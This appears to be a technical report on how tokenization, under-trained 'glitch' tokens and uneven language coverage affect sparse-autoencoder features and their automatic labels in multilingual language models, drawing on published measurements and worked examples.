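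### What fits into an activating example

Fertility, the average number of tokens per word, is hard to compare across languages because some languages express more in a single word than others. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) avoided this problem by counting tokens per word of the English original. They machine-translated prompts into nine languages and counted the tokens that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct would receive as input. The results ranged from 1.07 for Mandarin to 8.19 for Telugu. On Aya Expanse, a second multilingual model, they ranged from 1.15 for Mandarin to 9.19 for Telugu.

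Dividing an activating example's length in tokens by these figures shows how much content it can hold. Paulo and colleagues used examples of 32 tokens, and one of Neuronpedia's methods uses 24.

| Language | Tokens per English word | Content of 32 tokens, in English words | Content of 24 tokens, in English words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandarin | 1.07 | 29.9 | 22.4 |
| Amharic | 5.16 | 6.2 | 4.7 |
| Hindi | 5.34 | 6.0 | 4.5 |
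| Telugu | 8.19 | 3.9 | 2.9 |

At the Telugu rate, "The downpour flooded the cellar" would take about 41 tokens, too many for either window. An explainer shown the Mandarin version would get the whole sentence and about 25 words' worth of context, which might reveal whether the feature concerns rain, floods or damage to houses. Showing the explainer as much content in Telugu would take about 245 tokens, almost all of the 256-token chunk that Paulo and colleagues ran through the model at a time.

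Fine splitting also reduces how much content a very small sample holds. A sample of ten million tokens is expected to include about 100 tokens of Tigrinya. If Qwen2.5 splits Tigrinya about as finely as Amharic, which uses the same script, those tokens hold about as much content as 19 English words.

The token counts are measured and the window sizes are calculated from them, but the effect on labels is an inference. Labels from very short passages would probably be vaguer, or name a word when they should name a topic. Researchers could test this by labelling the same features twice, once with windows of equal token length and once with windows of equal content. The result would also depend on the tokenizer, so the Qwen2.5 figures don't apply to the Gemma models that Karne studied. Gemma 3's tokenizer, for example, uses far fewer tokens than GPT-2's for the same Hindi text.

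### Where the pieces become a word

A model that reads a word in pieces has to combine them somewhere, a process called detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) found that a representation of the whole word emerges at its last token. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) found that information about the separate pieces fades at that position in the early layers of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", so a feature for the word's meaning would most likely fire on "astern".

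Busigin and Pinter (2026) traced the process in more detail in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*. They took English words that have a token of their own, fed them to the model in two pieces, and compared the activations at the last piece with those for the intact word. High similarity meant the model had rebuilt the word. In Llama 2 7B, most of this rebuilding starts in the second layer. The attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens, carries a signal from the first piece to the last, and the rest of the layer combines this signal with the last piece's own vector.

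To test this account, Busigin and Pinter paired words that ended in the same piece but differed in how well the model rebuilt them, such as "po" + "or" (a success) and "err" + "or" (a failure). They copied the attention output from the successful run into the failed run. This alone moved the activations 53% of the way towards those of the successful word. Twelve models from eight families showed the same two-stage process, mostly within the first 6% to 30% of their layers.

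The model can also fail to rebuild a word from its pieces. When Busigin and Pinter split "advanced" into "ad" and "vanced", the model predicted nearly the same next words as for the intact word. When they split it into "advance" and "d", it predicted continuations such as "raft" and "iet", as if the "d" had begun a new word. Across the whole set, the model's top prediction matched its prediction for the intact word 78% of the time for the fifth of words it rebuilt best, and 24% of the time for the fifth it rebuilt worst.

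An English reader who sees "astern" marked inside "northeastern" can still recognise the word. A marked token in Telugu may be much harder to interpret. *Efficient Continual Pre-training of LLMs for Low-resource Languages* (2024) gives the example of వాతావరణ, meaning "atmosphere" or "weather", which becomes 14 tokens although it has only seven characters. All seven characters begin with the bytes E0 B0, so the count is consistent with each being split into two tokens, one for that pair and one for the final byte. The word's last token would then be A3, the last byte of the letter ణ. If the model rebuilds Telugu words as it does English ones, a weather feature would fire on that byte, and the software would mark a fragment with no visible connection to weather. Fuzzing, in which a scorer judges marked tokens, would have the same problem.

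Only the English half of that argument has been measured. Busigin and Pinter tested English alone, and their method requires words that have a single token, which excludes most words in a poorly covered script. They split words into at most six pieces, compared with 14 in the Telugu example. Words split into three pieces were recombined about three layers later than words split into two, and each further piece added less than one layer. The Telugu word might therefore be recombined later than most English words. In that case, an SAE would be trained on an early layer that represents the English words whole but the Telugu word as separate pieces.

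Automatic labelling can work on text outside the Latin script. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, labelled features of Llama 3.2 1B that fire mainly in one language. The median scores were 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, about the same as Paulo and colleagues reported for ordinary features. But Andrylie and colleagues used text from 15 languages chosen in advance, including Hindi, Thai and Japanese, and none was as badly fragmented as Shan or Santali.

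### A feature for part of a character

Feature 14748 of GPT-2 small may be a feature for a byte piece. Its Neuronpedia page gives two labels, "Japanese characters" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "specific encoded symbols or characters" from GPT-4o mini. The output token it promotes most appears on the page as "æĿ". GPT-2's software displays every byte as a printable symbol, with æ standing for E6 and Ŀ for 9D. These are the first two bytes of 64 characters, including 東 ("east"), 来 ("come"), 村 ("village") and 杯 ("cup").

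If the feature does respond to this piece, both labels are poor. "Japanese characters" is too narrow because Chinese also uses these characters, and too broad because thousands of Japanese characters begin with other bytes. "Specific encoded symbols or characters" could describe almost anything outside English. An accurate label would have to name the bytes, which few people searching a directory would understand.

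The feature's position in the model also limits what it can represent. Its SAE reads the residual stream before the first layer, where the vector at each token holds only that token's identity and its place in the text. The feature therefore cannot distinguish the start of 東 from the start of 来.

However, there is little evidence of what the feature does. Its page lists no known activations in a sample of 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens of mostly English web text, so there are no examples to check either label against. The token it promotes most is "æĿ", with a score of 0.98, followed by the English words "either" (0.87) and "him" (0.77). This list is weak evidence because the feature sits early in the model, and Andrylie and colleagues found that even language-specific features in shallow layers tend to promote generic tokens, often English ones. Feature 14748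 could represent this one byte piece or incomplete characters in general, or it could be a dead feature that never fires.

This is the smallest version of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. Its vocabulary covers only 195 three-byte characters, so its tokenizer splits most Japanese characters into byte pieces. GPT-4o's vocabulary covers 4,561, enough for most of the characters in everyday Japanese. In a model with a vocabulary like GPT-4o's, features for byte pieces would be more likely to appear in Shan or Santali than in Japanese. Tokenizers still break up much of the text in those two languages, and few interpretability researchers could read the examples.

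## Tokens the model has hardly seen in training

A model may have learned little about a word even when the tokenizer has a single token for it. GPT-5's vocabulary has a token for ауааԥсыра, the Abkhaz word for "population". In *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the word, and the model output a different word, apparently Malayalam for "people".

A token is under-trained if it appeared rarely or never in the model's training data. Many papers use the broader term "glitch token" for any token that makes a model behave oddly. The two groups overlap, but a model can also behave oddly on a token that appeared often in training.

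### How such tokens get into a vocabulary

Developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, usually from a smaller sample of text. A string that is frequent in that sample keeps its token even if the model's training text hardly contains it. The mismatch can be worse when developers reuse another project's tokenizer. Land and Bartolo, in *Fishing for Magikarp*, tested about 1,000 suspicious tokens in each of these models:

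| Model | Tokenizer | Confirmed as under-trained |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | Its own | 49 of 999 |
| GPT-J 6B | GPT-2's | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX 20B | Its own, built from the model's training corpus | 10 of 993 |
| OLMo v1.7 7B | GPT-NeoX's, slightly modified | 175 of 993 |

OLMo has over 17 times as many of these tokens as GPT-NeoX, though their vocabularies are nearly the same, so most of the difference probably comes from the training text. OpenAI's gpt-oss models may have the same problem. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes their training text as mostly English, but their tokenizer extends GPT-4o's, which has tokens for many other languages.

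A single document can be enough to create a token. The tokenizer data for StarCoder2, a family of code models, is public, so Land and Bartolo could trace some of its odd tokens to their origin. One very long token of "Lorem ipsum" filler came from a document about the length of variable names in Java. "Ostschwizertütsch", which refers to a Swiss German dialect, came from the word list of a Wordle game. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) uses this link between tokens and their sources to infer which datasets went into a tokenizer. Rare tokens provide most of the evidence, because common strings get a token whether or not a particular dataset was included.

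Merges can also leave behind tokens that rarely appear in training. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "TheNitrome", a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan". The tokenizer uses the longer token whenever the full name appears, so it rarely uses the shorter one. According to *Stop Taking Tokenizers for Granted* (2026), developers seldom identify under-trained tokens, and faults in a vocabulary persist through training and deployment.

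### Finding them in the model's weights

Training data is rarely public, so Land and Bartolo look for traces of under-training in the model itself. They first check the tokenizer by converting each token to text and tokenizing that text again. If this doesn't return the original token, they class it as unreachable, meaning that ordinary text never produces it. They exclude these tokens from the search, along with tokens that contain only part of a character, because neither kind suits the automatic prompts they use later.

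The next step uses the two vectors that the model stores for each token. The input vector, v, is what the model reads when the token appears in a text. The output vector, u, determines the token's score as a possible next token. For token i, the score is uᵢ · h, where h is the model's activation vector after the last layer. In the simplest form of training, one step changes the output vector by

change in uᵢ = −η (pᵢ − yᵢ) h

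Here η is a small step size, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to token i, and yᵢ is 1 if token i came next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, yᵢ is always 0, so every step pushes its output vector away from h. These steps push the output vectors of all unused tokens away from the same activations, so the vectors end up pointing in a similar direction.

To find that direction, Land and Bartolo average the output vectors of a set R of tokens known to be unused, such as placeholders reserved by the developers:

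r = (1/|R|) Σ uⱼ, summed over the tokens j in R

They then measure how far each token's output vector points away from this average, using the cosine distance:

dᵢ = 1 − (uᵢ · r) / (‖uᵢ‖ ‖r‖)

A distance near 0 means that the token resembles the unused ones.

The length of a token's input vector, ‖vᵢ‖, is a simpler clue. Training adjusts vᵢ only when token i appears in the input, apart from weight decay, a common setting that shrinks weights slightly at every step. An unused token's input vector therefore stays at its starting length, which is usually small, or shrinks towards zero. Land and Bartolo use this length for most models, but they use the cosine distance for those that share the same vectors between input and output, including GPT-2 and Gemma.

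Neither measure has a natural cut-off, so they take the most suspicious 2% of tokens and test them with three prompts. One prompt shows a device that repeats its input exactly, with many examples. Another asks what the token means, after an example in which the answer begins by repeating a nonsense word. The last repeats the token over and over and leaves the model to continue. Land and Bartolo record the token's probability at each of the next three positions and confirm it as under-trained if

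max P(token i) < 0.01, over all three prompts and all three positions

A normal token usually gets a high probability under these prompts, so the threshold is strict.

Land and Bartolo checked the method against OLMo's training data, using token counts that its developers supplied. Both measures correlated strongly with how often a token had appeared, for common tokens as well as rare ones. Land and Bartolo also ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens and confirmed 191 as under-trained. Of these, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious tokens, so testing only the top 2% would have found 92% of them.

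In 2024, they found under-trained tokens in every model they tested, typically 0.1–1% of the vocabulary. Some models fell outside that range:

| Model | Vocabulary | Tested | Confirmed | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 639 | 20 | 0.06% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 2,540 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 7B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 800 | 0.31% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 5,117 | 3,161 | 1.2% |
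| Qwen1.5 32B | 151,646 | 2,966 | 2,450 | 1.6% |

Because they tested only 2% of each vocabulary, the last column could not exceed about 2%. In Qwen1.5, 83% of the tested tokens failed, so the untested tokens probably include more failures. The two Gemma models share a vocabulary, but their counts differ by a factor of four, so a count for one model can't be assumed to hold for another with the same tokenizer.

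### Usernames, code and gambling sites

Many under-trained tokens are unrelated to low-resource languages. Most of the examples below come from Land and Bartolo. The Cebuano example comes from *Anomalous tokens in DeepSeek-V3 and R1*, a blog post about asking DeepSeek-V3 to repeat about 70,000 of its tokens.

| Kind | Examples | Vocabulary |
|---|---|---|
| Usernames | "RandomRedditor", "TheNitrome" | GPT-2 |
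| Code debris | "ForCanBeConverted", "useRalative" | GPT-4 |
| Advertising | "stockfotos" (stock photos) | Gemma |
| Advertising | 天天中彩票APP (an app for winning the lottery every day) | GPT-4o |
| Fragments of well-resourced languages | "gepublic", from the Dutch for "published" | Llama 2 |
| Fragments of well-resourced languages | 稲田大学, from the Japanese name of Waseda University | Rakuten 7B |
| Rare languages and scripts | A character from the Limbu script | Mistral |
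| Rare languages and scripts | "kasarangang", Cebuano for "moderate" | DeepSeek-V3 |

DeepSeek-V3 often confuses the Cebuano token "kasarangang" with other words beginning with K, but it also associates the token with temperature, possibly because Cebuano Wikipedia uses the word in that context. The blog post reports that most of the non-English glitch tokens were in Cebuano or other Philippine languages, but the search had already filtered out Chinese tokens.

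Language models also mishandle some Chinese tokens, even though Chinese has far more text online than Cebuano. For *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), experts reviewed the tokens in GPT-4o's vocabulary with more than two Chinese characters and marked 773 as polluted. Of these, 459 were about online gambling and 219 about adult content. GPT-4o could repeat only 54.2% of the polluted tokens exactly, compared with 96.0% of normal Chinese ones. GPT-4's vocabulary had no polluted tokens, and a detector the group trained found only 17 in DeepSeek-V3's.

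One web page in mC4, a public multilingual corpus, suggests how such phrases become tokens. The page is mostly an ordinary news article, but one gambling phrase appears 67 times in the text at its top and bottom. Zhang and colleagues suspect that models see these phrases in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, but rarely afterwards. If so, the model learned something about some of these tokens, but only from spam.

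### Searches in newer models

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, used a broader test. They asked models to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and classed it as a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. They identified 7,895 glitch tokens (4.3%) among the 182,517 tokens in three tokenizers' vocabularies.

*GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) searches for glitch tokens by looking for high entropy in the model's predictions. It asks the model to repeat a token and calculates the entropy of the next prediction, H = −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible tokens. Starting from one token, it estimates the entropy of 32 tokens with similar input vectors, tests the eight with the highest estimates and continues from the one with the highest entropy. On average across ten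 models, 612 of the first 1,000 tokens it picked were glitch tokens, about 10% more than with the best earlier method.

This approach may find tokens that a search for short input vectors would miss. In gpt-oss, Finke found about 936 tokens with very short vectors, almost all of them reserved placeholders or stray bytes. The odd tokens in Abkhaz, Thai and Chinese had unusually long vectors. Finke doesn't fully explain why, but the models could interpret some of the Chinese tokens, so those had probably appeared in training at least a few times. Land and Bartolo's check is good evidence for OLMo, but they acknowledge that vector length depends on how developers train a model.

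The most recent counts come from Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchPatch*, who gave every token in ten models the same three tasks as Li and colleagues. Four of the models had these results:

| Model | Vocabulary | Fails at least one task | Fails to repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 128,256 | 17.2% | 9.1% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 154,880 | 13.2% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 248,320 | 11.9% | 6.8% |
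| Gemma 4 31B | 262,144 | 13.8% | 8.3% |

These figures come from different tests, so they don't show that under-trained tokens have become ten or twenty times more common since 2024. Tang and colleagues count a token as failed if the model's answer to one repetition prompt isn't an exact match. Land and Bartolo require the token's probability to be below 1% on prompts designed to make repetition easy. The rate was 0.43% for Llama 3 8B on their test and 9.1% on the newer one for Llama 3.1 8B, which has the same tokenizer. The model has probably seen many of the tokens in the newer count fairly often but still repeats them unreliably. The results do show that unreliable tokens remain common in 2026 models.

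Tang and colleagues also found that models often understand the pieces of a glitch token better than the token itself. A model correctly described "fort awesome" as an icon library, but described "fortawesome", which is a single token, as a game about building forts. Their repair method looks for other token sequences that spell the same text, tests the most promising ones and substitutes the best whenever the glitch token appears. It repaired 85.1% of glitch tokens on average without changing the model's weights.

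A cruder repair is to delete the merge that creates a glitch token, but other words may depend on that merge. In Qwen3.8, deleting the merge for "rastructure" also broke "Infrastructure". About 5% of Qwen3.8's glitch tokens have no alternative spelling because they are already short units or single bytes.

### Why rare scripts are a separate problem

A poorly covered script can cause trouble even when none of its tokens are under-trained. Some of the byte pieces in the Shan word for "you" also occur in many other scripts, so GPT-4 has probably seen them very often, but it has rarely seen the sequence that makes up the word.

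| | Tokens common in training | Tokens rare in training |
|---|---|---|
| Well-covered language | Ordinary English | A username with its own token |
| Poorly covered language | Shan in byte pieces | An Abkhaz word with its own token |

A search for under-trained tokens could find none even if the model handles Shan badly. It could also flag hundreds of tokens in a model that handles every major language well. Adding tokens for a rare language reduces the number needed to encode its text, but the new tokens may be under-trained if the model's training data includes little of that language.

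The searches also leave out many of the tokens that matter most for rare scripts. Land and Bartolo list partial characters separately and don't run the repetition test on them. Wu and colleagues filter out tokens that can't be decoded. The DeepSeek search dropped nearly half of the vocabulary, including most Chinese. Tang and colleagues include partial characters, with spelling and counting done byte by byte, but their totals don't separate these from other tokens. The published counts are therefore weak evidence of how well models have learned the byte pieces of Shan or Santali.

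*Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers* (2024) studies tokens that contain partial characters, and hypothesises that they depend heavily on their neighbours and become fragile in unfamiliar pairs. Models were much more likely to make things up when given unusual pairs of these tokens. In Llama 3.1, splitting the same phrases differently reduced the rate by 90%. This supports the idea that the combination of tokens can cause errors, not just how each token was trained. But because the pairs were chosen to be improbable, the result doesn't show how often real Shan text causes such errors.

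### What this implies for features and labels

An SAE gains as little from learning a feature for a very rare token as from learning one for a very rare language. A token that appears once in every 100 million tokens would appear about 40 times in the training text of the smallest Gemma Scope SAEs. Its expected count in the ten-million-token sample that Paulo and colleagues searched is 0.1.

Even much more common tokens would provide few examples. If all 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary were equally frequent, each would appear about 39 times in ten million tokens, just short of the 40 passages that Paulo and colleagues show their explainer. Real frequencies are very uneven, so most tokens appear less often than that. If a feature fires on only one such token, its label must be based on only a few passages.

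Those few passages may also be misleading. For the Chinese gambling phrase, dozens of examples could come from one news page, so the explainer might describe the news story. For the "Lorem ipsum" token, it might describe Java. Both labels would fit the examples well, but readers would learn little from them about what else makes each feature fire.

The nearest measurements come from *Tokenized SAEs* (Dooms and Wilhelm, 2025), which found that an SAE trained on GPT-2 small reconstructed the activations of rarer tokens less accurately. The most common tokens tended to get their own features, while less common ones shared features, usually with tokens of similar meaning. But one feature the paper examined on Neuronpedia fired on "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", which have no obvious connection. When a common token and a rare one share a feature, most activating examples will contain the common one,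 and the label may not mention the rare one.

GPT-2 small is an old and very small model, and Dooms and Wilhelm looked at how common tokens were rather than whether the model had learned them. There seems to be no published test of SAE features or their labels on tokens known to be under-trained. Such a token might still activate the relevant features. GPT-5 answered the Abkhaz word for "population" with a word for "people", so a feature for groups of people might well activate on that token. A token whose input vector has shrunk almost to zero would be different, because the model could get its meaning only from the surrounding text.

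Researchers could test this with models that already have SAEs. Wu and colleagues searched for glitch tokens in the chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models, and the Llama Scope and Gemma Scope suites cover those model families. Tang and colleagues' repairs would supply matched inputs, since each pairs a glitch token with a sequence of normal tokens that spells the same text. If a feature labelled "icon libraries" fired on the pieces of "fortawesome" but not on the single token, its label would be correct for one version and wrong for the other, although the text is identical.

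## Which features are learned for which languages and scripts

A label can only describe a feature that the SAE has learned, so if an SAE has no feature for a concept in Khmer, better examples or a better explainer won't produce a label for it. Researchers have measured how strongly features fire in different languages and how many features languages share. Most of this work is about grammar or language itself, and less is known about concepts such as fraud or violence.

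### Why training favours frequent patterns

A feature helps the SAE in proportion to how often it fires and how much error it removes each time:

saving = p × g

An SAE has a fixed number of features, so training tends to produce features for which p × g is large, where p is the share of training tokens on which the feature fires and g is the average reduction in squared error on those tokens. Andrylie and colleagues cite *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a 2024 Anthropic paper on Claude 3 Sonnet, for the finding that concepts frequent in the training text are more likely to get their own feature.

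The effect on Serbian depends on how the model represents a concept. Suppose the model adds a vector of length 1 to its activations whenever a text mentions heavy rain, which happens on one token in 1,000 in every language. If the vector is the same in English and Serbian, a feature learned from English works equally well in Serbian, despite the shortage of Serbian text.

Now suppose that the two vectors point in somewhat different directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8. The English feature then fires on Serbian at 0.8 of its English strength and leaves a squared error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. With English at 41% of the text and Serbian at 0.25%, the savings are:

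English feature, on English text: 0.41 × 0.001 × 1 = 0.00041

extra Serbian feature: 0.0025 × 0.001 × 0.36 = 0.0000009

The extra feature saves only about 1/450 as much, so the SAE would probably use the English feature for both languages. An auditor would find one feature with an English label that fires more weakly in Serbian. If that feature had a firing threshold of 0.85, it would not fire in Serbian. These numbers are invented, but researchers can check the prediction that features should fire more weakly on languages that the model represents differently from English.

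### Weaker activations outside English

Sin, Huseynov and Zhang (2025), in *Uncovering Cross-Linguistic Disparities in LLMs using Sparse Autoencoders*, measured feature activation strengths in Gemma 2 2B. They took English phrases from Neuronpedia on which a feature fired at 80% or more of its maximum, and cut each to a seven-token window around the peak. They then machine-translated the windows into nine languages and compared how strongly the same features fired.

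In all 26 layers, features fired less strongly on Indonesian, Catalan, Hindi, Marathi and Malayalam than on a group of languages with more text. The gap was widest in layer 6, at 26.27%, and was 19.89% in the last layer. Individual languages varied far more than the two groups did. Averaged over all layers, activations in the nine languages ranged from 5% to 57% of the English level and were lowest in Malayalam and Marathi.

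Part of this difference comes from choosing English phrases that activate a feature at nearly its maximum. Even an English paraphrase would usually score lower, so English paraphrases would have made a useful control. Some features also respond to spelling, and a feature for words that begin with "sta" should not fire on the Hindi word for "station". Sin and colleagues acknowledge that translation errors may have added to the gap, particularly in the languages with less text. Their tables also list English among the high-resource languages, which would widen the gap between the groups if the averages include it.

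### Whether the model or the SAE is responsible

Sin and colleagues think the gap reflects the model's difficulty with these languages rather than a fault in the SAE. They compared the model's activations for English phrases and their translations, before the SAE processed them, and found that they were similar. In the middle layers, the cosine similarity stayed above 0.8 for every language except Malayalam and Marathi.

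That result suggests that the SAE causes the difference, since the activations going in are similar and the features coming out are not. But the comparison is too coarse to settle the matter, because Sin and colleagues averaged the activations over each phrase. Two such averages can be similar because much of the vector is common to all text, even if the part that represents the concept differs.

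Benchmark results support their view better. Gemma 2 2B scored between 26% and 30% in Malayalam on three multiple-choice tests, where guessing would give about 25%. A model that understands so little Malayalam can hardly represent most concepts well in it. Across languages, the activation gap also correlated with accuracy at −0.93 to −0.95. However, the SAE was also trained mostly on English text, so a shortage of text could have weakened both the model and the SAE in the same languages.

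The model's weakness outside English explains the lower feature activation less convincingly for Spanish and Italian. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, the model scored 63% in Spanish and 58% in Italian, compared with 76% in English. Yet no other language's features fired at more than 57% of the English level on average.

Sin and colleagues also fine-tuned the model to bring its activations in other languages closer to those in English. Malayalam activations in layer 20 rose by 88%, but the test results were mixed:

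| Test in Malayalam | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 26.34% | 27.77% |
| MMLU (factual knowledge) | 29.05% | 25.10% |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 29.44% | 27.03% |

Stronger activations therefore did not make the model better at Malayalam overall. For an auditor, how strongly a feature activates in a language is a poor guide to how well the model understands that language.

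There is more direct evidence about the SAE from Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts*. They trained an SAE for Llama 3 8B on 250 million tokens of the Pile, most of them English, and checked how well it worked in nine languages. The measure compares the model's prediction loss in three conditions:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L_SAE) / (L₀ − L)

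L is the model's normal loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L₀ is the loss when zeros replace them. A perfect reconstruction would score 100%.

| Language | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| French | 92.9% |
| English | 92.6% |
| Indonesian | 92.1% |
| German | 90.3% |
| Dutch | 90.0% |
| Japanese | 87.6% |
| Finnish | 85.8% |
| Turkish | 85.2% |
| Chinese | 81.2% |

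The SAE loses about two and a half times as much in Chinese as in English (18.8% against 7.4%), so it seems to contribute to the problem. But the ranking doesn't simply follow the amount of text online, since Chinese comes last despite having far more than Indonesian, which does almost as well as English. Similarity to English, in script or in how words are built, may matter as much. None of the nine languages is as poorly resourced as Khmer or Tigrinya, for which the loss could be much larger.

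Both causes probably contribute, but nobody has measured how much each does. One way to separate them would be to train two SAEs on the same model, one with mostly English text and one with balanced text. Any gap that disappeared with balanced text would be due to the SAE.

### Grammatical features that languages share

If the model represents a concept in the same way in every language, one feature can represent it in all of them, and an English label will be enough to describe that feature. Brinkmann and colleagues found many such features for grammar in Llama 3 8B, whose training text was more than 90% English, and Aya 23 8B, which was built for 23 languages.

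For each of those languages, they trained probes to detect grammatical properties, such as plural number or past tense, from the activations in a middle layer. They then estimated which SAE features most influenced each probe and compared the top 32 across languages. For some properties, the overlap (the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists) reached 50%, which would mean about 21 shared features for two lists of 32.

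One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. Another fired on plural nouns in English, German, Finnish and Indonesian. The label "plural nouns" would be correct for that feature in Finnish even if the explainer had only English examples.

The probes also relied mostly on the shared features. When Brinkmann and colleagues switched off every feature that was influential in at least two languages, the Llama 3 probes' average performance fell to 61%, close to chance. Switching off only the most widely shared quarter of those features lowered it to 67%. Both models shared features to a similar extent, so a model doesn't seem to need balanced training text to develop common features for grammar.

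To test whether these features affect what the model writes, the researchers turned up single features during translation between English, German and French. This often changed the gender, number or tense of the translation and rarely affected the other properties. Turning up the past-tense feature also changed the English translation of a Turkish sentence from "is showing" to "showed". Some attempts had no effect or produced nonsense, partly because the feature had to be set far above its normal range.

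Features for fraud or violence may not behave in the same way. Plural number and past tense occur in a large share of sentences, so a shared feature for them greatly reduces the SAE's error, but fraud is a much rarer topic. The study also covered only languages that Aya's developers chose to support. At most half of the influential features were common to the languages compared. Brinkmann and colleagues found that the number of languages per feature roughly follows a power law, with many features that matter in only a few languages and a small number that matter in nearly all.

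### Features for a single language

To find features at the other extreme, Andrylie and colleagues adapted a measure from research on neurons called language activation probability entropy (LAPE). For each language k, they calculate pₖ, the share of tokens on which the feature fires. They divide these shares by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and take the entropy of the result:

p′ₖ = pₖ / Σ pⱼ

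LAPE = −Σ p′ₖ ln p′ₖ

A low value means that most of the firing is in one language. Here are four invented features in four languages:

| Feature | English | Russian | Hindi | Thai | LAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 12% | 0.24 |
| B | 0% | 12% | 12% | 0% | 0.69 |
| C | 12% | 12% | 12% | 12% | 1.39 |
| D | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1.39 |

Feature A is nearly exclusive to Thai. Feature C fires 120 times as often as feature D, but the two have the same LAPE because the measure doesn't depend on overall frequency.

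Andrylie and colleagues therefore added two conditions. In at least one language, a feature must fire on more than 10% of tokens and in at least 98% of the example texts. They call a feature language-specific if no other language reaches half of its highest firing rate. In Llama 3.2 1B, 540 of about two million features were specific to one of 15 languages, and another 503 were shared by two or more. The language-specific features were mostly in the middle and late layers, while those shared by nine or more languages were mostly in the early and middle layers.

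A feature for heavy rain could never meet these conditions, because it would have to fire on a tenth of all tokens. The method finds features that fire on almost any text in a language, whatever the topic. These features mark the language, and a model that has them can also have features for rain, fraud or the past tense that are shared across languages.

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, found similar language-specific features with a simpler method. They took a feature's average activation in one language and subtracted its average across nine others. In Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, this difference was far larger for one feature than for the rest in most languages.

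They then removed the top two features for a language from the model's activations by subtracting the part of the activation vector along each feature's direction. The model became much worse at predicting text in that language, but its predictions in other languages changed little. Related languages were a partial exception. In six layers of Gemma 2 2B, the second-ranked French feature was also one of the top two for Spanish, so removing it affected both.

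These language features respond to context as well as to individual words. When Deng and colleagues put a Spanish phrase before a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature fired more strongly on the noun and the noun's own language feature fired less. The effect was larger for French than for Korean. The label "Spanish text" could therefore be right even when the marked token in an activating example is a French word.

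A feature can also fire most often in one language and most strongly in another. Andrylie and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.2 1B that fires mainly on Turkish text but most strongly on verb endings in Romance languages such as French and Spanish. An explainer given only the strongest examples would probably describe Romance verbs and miss Turkish.

The counts from this study suggest that the number of language-specific features is not a good measure of how well an SAE covers a language. EleutherAI trained the SAEs on a sample of RedPajama-v2 that consists of 74% English documents, 8% German, 7% Spanish, 7% French and 4% Italian. These five languages had fewer specific features than the other ten, which include Thai, Korean and Bulgarian.

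Andrylie and colleagues suggest that English features may be finer-grained, so many of them don't fire often enough to count. For example, an SAE trained on a great deal of English could have separate features for conversation and formal prose, while all of Thai activates the same few. If so, having many markers could be a sign of coarse coverage. Related vocabulary may also make it harder for a European language to have features of its own. Script can't be the whole explanation, because Portuguese, Turkish and Vietnamese also use Latin letters and are among the other ten.

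Paulo and colleagues searched the same corpus for activating examples, so their explainer would hardly ever have seen one in Serbian.

### A switch to English that features hardly capture

Some of what a model computes about language may not correspond to any small set of features. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, studied pairs of translation tasks with the same content, where the model did well in one direction and badly in another. They copied the activation vector at the last prompt token from the successful run into the failing one, one layer at a time, to see what information the vector carried.

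In Gemma 3 4B, a vector copied from a translation into English at layer 15 or 16 switched most outputs to English. The effect was the same whether the vector came from the same sentence, an unrelated sentence or an average over many sentences. The sentence's content began to carry over only at layer 17. The model selected most other target languages later, around layers 22 to 24. Qwen3.5 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed the same stages in the same order, although the first two stages were less clearly separated in Llama.

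Qian and Scherrer then looked for the switch in Gemma Scope 2. At layer 13, the 50 most relevant features accounted for 80% of the difference between the English and non-English activations. At layers 15 and 16, where the switch takes effect, they accounted for only 48% and 54%. Doubling the number of features to 100 barely raised these figures. Adding or removing features that the researchers had linked to particular languages left the share of English outputs at 0–5%, the same as with no intervention. Copying the whole vector raised the share to 76–97%.

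A person searching this SAE's labels would therefore be unlikely to find the switch, even though it has a large effect on the output. Qian and Scherrer point out that a different SAE might capture it. But the SAEs they used were accurate overall, measured as 1 − ‖x̂ − x‖ / ‖x‖, where x is the activation vector and x̂ its reconstruction. Gemma Scope 2 scored between 0.90 and 0.96 at the last token of the prompt. So an SAE can reconstruct most of an activation and still break up or miss a part that strongly affects the output.

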